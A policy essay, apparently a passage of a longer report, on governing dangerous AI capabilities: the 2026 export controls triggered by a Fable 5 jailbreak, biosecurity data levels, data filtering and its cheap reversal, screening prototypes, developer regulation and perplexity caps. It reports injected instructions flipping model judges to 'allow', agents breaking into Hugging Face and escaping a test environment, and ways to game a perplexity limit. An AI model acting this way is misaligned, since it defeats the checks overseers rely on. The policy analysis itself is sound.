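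A developer that hosts its model keeps much of the control it would lose if others could copy it. It sells answers and keeps the weights, much as a power company sells electricity and keeps the uranium. But unlike electricity customers, who can't extract uranium from the power they buy, a model's users can copy some of its ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

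### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national anywhere. This was the closest any government has come to treating an AI model as a controlled material. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

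#### What triggered the letter

The two sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI official, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that a jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

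Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all models would stop nearly every new release.

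Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger without the technical evidence. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from them. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

#### Whether the law allowed it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a company to get a licence, by letter and without first consulting the public, when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

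The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter restricted Canadian and Russian customers equally. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation worldwide.

More basically, a customer who uses a hosted model may not receive an export at all, because the weights never leave Anthropic's machines. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

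The department might answer that giving someone access to a model is equivalent to handing it over, because the model can be distilled. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat ordinary software that way. Showing a foreign national in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the version a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

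Rozenshtein suggests a different justification, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. This fits the law better, but it supports blocking only those answers, and the letter named whole models.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Three days later Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access resumed the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts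 curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

#### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In October, Conner (2026) argued that the framework amounted to a licensing system anyway, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, published online by Lawfare. The government still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

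In August, Conner had argued more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that other companies could hardly treat the government's requests as optional after it had forced one company to withdraw its models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also called the system licensing in all but name.

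AI companies now wait for permission, at least for their most capable models. But they have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal, whereas a reactor operator knows which examination to pass and what could lead to losing the licence. Conner worries that a president could use this discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. Defenders of the system could reply that Congress has passed no suitable law and that officials cannot ignore a serious flaw while they wait for one. That argument would justify a temporary order better than a secret permanent framework.

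The episode provides little evidence that the government could track and contain model weights as it does fissile material. The controls stopped a service, and they took effect within hours because Anthropic held all the weights. If Anthropic had published them, the government's letter could not have recalled them, a limit that Khawam (2026) acknowledges in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls on software and data have historically been much less effective than those on physical goods.

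A control limited to the weights would have affected the foreign researchers who work directly with the weights, but not customers. Rozenshtein points out that these researchers might include the people needed to repair the safeguards. In the longer term, such a rule could drive away the foreign experts that American AI companies depend on.

### How a list could name a general ability

A list of controlled materials works because an inspector can check whether something is on it. A laboratory can identify anthrax bacteria or measure how enriched a uranium sample is. No instrument measures research ability in the same way. The June letter avoided this problem by naming two products, so it did not cover a competitor's model with the same abilities and might not have covered Anthropic's next model.

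Mayer Brown expects that officials could eventually write a general entry, using a temporary category in the export rules for items that do not yet have their own classification. Officials would first have to choose a threshold.

#### Computing power

The simplest threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, and nobody has to test the finished model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

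But the amount of computation says little about hazard. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the small units of data from which a model learns. A model of proteins with 3 billion weights, trained on 315 billion tokens, therefore takes about:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 3.15 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than one ten-thousandth of the 2025 threshold. The list would leave out specialised biology models this small, however useful they were for designing a virus, but could include a large model used mostly to write business emails. As training methods improve, developers also need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models.

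#### Measured ability

Officials could instead test what a model can do. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the hardest part of carrying out the June executive order is defining which models count as "covered". An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review. It gives the example of encryption, where the length of the key can serve as a rough public measure of strength. AI has no equally good number, because two models with similar scores on general benchmarks can differ considerably in how well they do real research.

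Tests for a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would be more useful. But a list based on these tests would restrict models for that ability and would not cover general research ability.

Officials would have to raise any threshold as downloadable models improved. The 2025 rule allowed for this by exempting models less powerful than the best model with published weights. If downloadable models were nine months behind the leaders, a threshold just above the best downloadable model would restrict each new leading model for about nine months. That could give defenders time to repair software or strengthen DNA screening. Uranium, by contrast, has been on control lists for decades, and no free substitute has made those controls pointless.

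### Controlling hazardous training data

A narrower version of the proposal would control some of the data used to train models. The most worrying biological data covers a small part of biology, and producing it takes skilled people and well-equipped laboratories. This makes the data more like a scarce material than trained model weights are, although both are equally easy to copy.

#### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

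*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the levels in the two systems do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open |
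| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive or avoid detection | Only for people with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | Which changes make possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Only after screening in advance |

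At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a secure research environment, a computer system that lets them analyse data without taking it away. To train a model on level 3 data, a scientist would send code to the system, which would run it on isolated machines. Reviewers would check the results before releasing them, and the scientist could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to analyse patients' records. Nobody has shown that these systems work for large-scale AI training, which needs far more computing power.

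The rules would apply only to new data, because controlling what is already public would be nearly impossible. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because researchers have waited months for access to human genetic data. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

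This proposal is more precise than controlling weights, and it could interfere little with ordinary science. But it depends on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which its proponents concede is uncertain. Some existing models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If public sequences turn out to be enough, restricting new measurements will protect much less.

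#### What happens when developers leave data out

Developers can also remove hazardous material from their own training data. Experiments have tested whether a model loses the dangerous ability, whether it keeps its other abilities, and how easily someone can reverse the change.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, did this with language models by removing text about dual-use biology from their training data. The models performed poorly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on selected data. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, much longer than models with safeguards added after training.

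Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left different sets of viral proteins out of the training data. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 per cent of the entries.

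One test asked the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 when the models were trained on the full data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore prevented much of the improvement that larger models would have made on viral proteins, with almost no effect on their improvement on other proteins.

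The average hides large differences between viruses. In the largest model, most of the drop was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its score on the influenza family fell by only 0.018, even though influenza is a much more likely source of a pandemic. The tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody knows how a drop in these scores would affect someone's chance of making a weapon.

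Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the filter, restoring the average scores at every model size. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the language model filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is many more than other safeguards withstand, but a determined group could easily afford it.

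Filtering would still stop people who lack the data or technical skill to reverse it. Reversing it also cost more in larger models, so filtering might become a real obstacle in models much larger than these. For the proteins tested, however, most of the missing data is already public.

One result supports controlling the data itself. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the data, the model generally got worse at those families and stayed about as good at others, so it could not easily infer one family from the rest. If that holds for larger models, withholding data on a newly discovered virus could limit what they learn about it. Two of the researchers, Maiwald and Crook, had also helped write the proposal for data levels, so it would be useful for others to repeat the experiment.

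#### Research ability without the hazardous data

Leaving data out of training works best when a model can only repeat or extend what it has learned. A model with research ability could search for the missing information or read it in documents a user supplied. Maiwald and colleagues note that information in a prompt may make filtering less effective. A sufficiently capable model might eventually plan experiments to produce new data, but it would still need a laboratory to run them.

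Access controls partly address this objection, because a model cannot look up unpublished data. They help much less outside biology. Finding flaws in encryption takes ordinary mathematics and computer science, and a developer who removed those subjects from a model's training would also remove its ability to repair the flaws.

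## Approaches designed for AI

Vetting users and guarding weights adapt rules that governments first made for people or materials. Governments could instead regulate the tasks people give to AI models or the companies that develop them, limit how capable models may become, or leave capabilities unrestricted and make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. Each approach addresses different gaps in existing law, which are easiest to see when an AI agent takes over part of Hannah Boyd's job.

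### Boyd's study with an AI agent

Suppose Boyd leaves her university to start a small American company with no federal money. She wants to know how a flu virus that is not a select agent might escape a new antibody treatment. She gives the question to an AI agent, which reads the literature, designs altered versions of the virus and writes a protocol. The agent sends the protocol to a contract laboratory, which runs experiments for paying customers. The laboratory orders the DNA, and its staff and robots make and test the viruses. The agent then uses the results to choose the next batch.

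| Step | Existing American rule | Who has the duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent designs the viruses | None, apart from the AI developer's own terms of use | Nobody, by law | The whole design stage |
| The laboratory orders DNA | No federal screening requirement for private buyers | The supplier, if it chooses to screen | A supplier that screens checks the laboratory and may never hear of Boyd |
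| The laboratory makes the viruses | Workplace safety law, and the NIH guidelines if the laboratory takes NIH money for similar work | The laboratory | Nobody has to ask whether the experiment should happen at all |
| Results come back | None | Nobody | The agent can order another batch before a person reads the results |
| Somebody is hurt | Liability and criminal law | Boyd, her company, the laboratory and perhaps the AI developer | It may be hard to prove what each of them knew |

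If Boyd had federal funding, some of these gaps would close. She would have to attest to whether her plan counted as dangerous gain-of-function research. The exemption for computational work would not cover her, because she intends to build what the agent designs. She would also have to stop if a result looked dangerous and report it within 24 hours. That duty depends on a scientist watching the results. If the agent receives them overnight and orders the next batch, the work may have gone much further before Boyd sees them.

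If the virus were a select agent, the laboratory would have to register and the FBI would check everyone there with access to it, including those carrying out the experiment. The FBI would not vet whoever chose the experiment, because Boyd never enters the building and a search of criminal and immigration records would be meaningless for an AI agent.

### Regulating tasks

A task rule would govern requests to AI models by type, as existing rules do for experiments. A request for help making a virus resistant to treatment would need review regardless of which model received it or how good that model was at other tasks. Officials could require the review while the plan exists only on a computer, or when a laboratory is about to carry it out.

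The Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended that developers of biological design tools screen the tools' inputs and outputs, and sign designs cryptographically so that others can trace them. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for plans to edit the human genome, as in gene therapy. It was built because existing safeguards don't cover the design stage. People can get around a model's refusals by rewording their requests, and DNA suppliers see only the sequence ordered, so they cannot tell, for example, where in a patient's genome a doctor will insert it. The location matters because in some early gene therapy trials, inserted DNA switched on a cancer-related gene and patients developed leukaemia.

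An agent using the prototype submits its plan as a form with fixed fields. The software checks what genetic material the plan would insert and where, what type of edit it would make, whether children could inherit the change, and how much of the genome it would alter. It allows the plan, flags it for a person to review, or refuses it. It also issues a signed record of its decision, which a laboratory could ask to see before starting work.

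The software ignores any text around the form, so an agent cannot get around the rules by adding arguments. Ali and colleagues also tested language models as judges of the same kind of plan. When they hid instructions in the text, the downloadable models changed their decisions from "block" to "allow".

The evidence that the prototype makes good decisions is thinner. A separate classifier, which is not yet part of the released software, caught 72 per cent of the toxin sequences in a test while wrongly flagging about 1.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The plausible range for the first figure runs from 43 to 89 per cent. The prototype refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but those plans came from only three templates. The highest refusal rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, depends on whether one counts the plans or the templates as independent tests:

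288 independent plans: 1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1 per cent

3 independent templates: 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63 per cent

So the test cannot rule out that the prototype would refuse many legitimate plans of other kinds.

Someone could evade a task rule by dividing a forbidden project into harmless-looking parts and giving each part to a different model. The prototype's monitor caught such attempts within a single session, at least the types its designers had in mind, but developers can't see what users ask competitors' models to do. Attackers can also choose tools that nobody screens. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

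Supporters of task rules can reply that the parts of the project have to come together in a laboratory. A contract laboratory sees the protocol it will follow and can refuse to start without evidence of a review. To avoid the check, an attacker would have to build their own laboratory or split the physical work between several, which is harder than splitting a conversation. A law could therefore require laboratories to have risky experiments reviewed before doing them, regardless of who paid or whether a person or a model wrote the protocol. Britain already regulates the containment of genetically modified microbes in much this way. According to Ali and colleagues, most links between design software and automated laboratories are still trial runs, so governments can still set the rule before the practice spreads.

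This reply does not work for code-breaking, which needs no laboratory. Officials can still ask companies to stop a category of task, as the NSA did in December, but they then depend on the companies to recognise those tasks.

### Regulating developers

A developer chooses what to train, how thoroughly to test it, which filters to run and how well to guard the weights, and these decisions affect every task its models do. Some of them also matter before a model has customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule on customers' requests would not have applied to those agents.

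*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. They would also have to limit how quickly they use new models to improve later ones. The government could block training it considered too dangerous. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

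California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to influence AI governance in other states and abroad.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than the ones METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

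Amodei had given a reason for such access in September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him conceding that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company can look for what the reports leave out. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can impose penalties, METR is a non-profit that Anthropic invited in. It can publish a warning but cannot order the company to act on it. Legislation could give evaluators a legal right of access and require companies to respond to their findings.

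#### The speed limit on self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones, with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

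Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days, and work on each one cannot start until the previous model can help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by about 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working in the meantime. The wait might do more good by giving people time to find faults in a model before it can pass them on to its successor than by slowing progress.

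#### Objections to the developer proposals

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who had defended the June export controls, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford auditors and long risk assessments, so a law requiring both could protect it from smaller competitors.

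Supporters can point out that a law covering only the most advanced models would apply to Anthropic from the start and exempt a small company until it caught up. This addresses the worry about small companies fairly well. But Anthropic's preferred tests may still be the wrong ones, which is a good reason for an independent regulator to choose the tests.

Other objections are more practical. An American law would not bind foreign developers or stop anyone from running a model they had already downloaded. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but coordination would take time and might fail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development before long, but complains that nobody yet knows how this would work. Congress may soon have to decide, because Democrats take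 control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though the White House may oppose it.

A law regulating AI developers could let outsiders check whether a company's safeguards would detect a dangerous request from Boyd, and hold the company responsible if it knew they would not. The law would not decide whether her flu experiment should go ahead.

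### Limiting how capable models may become

Societies do not limit how good a scientist may become. Guam's register of martial artists, which hardly restricts anyone, is about as close as existing law comes to an upper limit on ability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much more ambitious limit for AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people.

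Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. OpenAI wants every leading developer to accept the same limits, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

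The purpose is mainly to keep people in control of AI, and less to stop terrorists from using it. Measuring general ability makes more sense for the first aim than for the second. A model's score in general science is a poor guide to whether it could help make a weapon, but people will probably find it harder to supervise a model as it surpasses them in more subjects. Human scientists rarely pose this problem, because other experts can usually follow even the best scientists' work.

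#### Perplexity as the yardstick

A general limit needs a general measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

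OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure, perplexity, in late November. He published OpenAI's own figures even though, he wrote, "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity has an advantage over most tests because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

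On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it is trained on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated them the same. By Lorica's account, Kaplan also warned that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

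Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

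#### Gaming the limit

A developer close to the limit would want its model to look less able. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version of the trick would also work. Suppose that one token in 100 contained a Z, and that a developer trained a model to give each of those tokens a probability of only 10⁻³⁰:

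added loss ≈ 1/100 × ln(10³⁰) ≈ 0.69

perplexity multiplied by e^0.69 ≈ 2

The model would look about twice as bad at predicting text, yet it could do nearly all the same research. An auditor would notice something this crude, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training text or how it splits words into tokens, since the company might have good technical reasons.

Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's concern that companies could keep discovering better training methods during the delay without using them. Ability might then jump as soon as the limit rose or somebody broke it. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

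They still support a limit on perplexity, provided that an independent body judges compliance. The delay would give safety researchers more time even if faster progress followed, and companies could improve the rules as problems appeared. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal as a way to slow development across the industry. But perplexity on ordinary text would not identify a small model trained on DNA that was good at designing viruses. A limit on future models would also not prevent Boyd's study if existing agents could already plan it.

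### Leaving ability free and strengthening defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much less effort into restricting models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A model often lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. For example, a persuasive email could be part of an honest sales campaign or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails, to operate after the model has produced its output. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared if the restrictions failed.

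In biology, their approach would favour DNA synthesis screening, early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production. Screening reduces the chance that an attacker gets the necessary materials. The other measures reduce the damage if an attack succeeds, and modest improvements can have a large effect because infections multiply. If each infected person infects three others on average, one case leads to about 59,000 (3¹⁰) new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and quick isolation prevent 40 per cent of infections, each person infects 1.8 others, and the tenth round has about 360 cases. If they prevent 70 per cent, each person infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out.

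These defences work without anyone having to identify the attacker, assess the model or know who holds its weights. They would also protect people in a natural pandemic or after an accident at Boyd's contract laboratory, so they would be worth funding even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon.

Building defences takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adopt AI over decades, which would leave time to adapt. That expectation now looks doubtful for attacks that need only a computer, because AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography that will take years to replace. A new contagious disease could also spread around the world before factories had made enough vaccine.

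Defenders can use AI too. They got a head start on the cryptographic flaws, but only because the companies that found the flaws had the most capable models and chose to be careful. Relying on resilience makes more sense in biology, where the difficulty of laboratory work still gives governments some time to build defences. Governments may not pay for those defences, however, because spending on preventing rare disasters has few visible results.

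### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What officials or companies can observe | Who is responsible | Does it need a measure of general ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tasks | Requests, experimental plans and laboratory orders | The person who wants the work done, and the AI service or laboratory that does it | No |
| Regulate developers | Training, testing, safeguards, incidents and internal use | The developer | Usually a rough one, to decide which companies to cover |
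| Limit ability | Perplexity and other test scores | The developer | Yes, and an accurate one |
| Strengthen defences | DNA orders, software flaws and outbreaks | Suppliers, software companies and public health agencies | No |

Regulating developers and limiting ability both involve measuring models, but measurement errors matter much less when regulating developers. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds are crude signs of danger, but a harmless company that exceeds both only has to publish documents and report incidents. A company wrongly caught by a limit on ability could not build its next model.

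Task rules and physical defences put responsibility on people who have never had to think much about AI. A contract laboratory would have to start checking its customers' protocols, and it might need experts who could recognise a dangerous plan. Large laboratories could spread that cost over many experiments, but small ones might struggle.

The most useful change for Boyd's study would be to require the contract laboratory to have risky experiments reviewed, because no existing rule requires anyone to consider whether a privately funded experiment like hers should happen. The law could also require a person to approve each new batch after reading the results of the last one. This would delay the agent by hours or days, which is short for a study that involves growing viruses. DNA suppliers could ask the laboratory to name the customer behind an order, so that Boyd could not pass customer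 screening on the laboratory's reputation. A rule on developers would add the most if she could do the whole project on a computer, without a laboratory.
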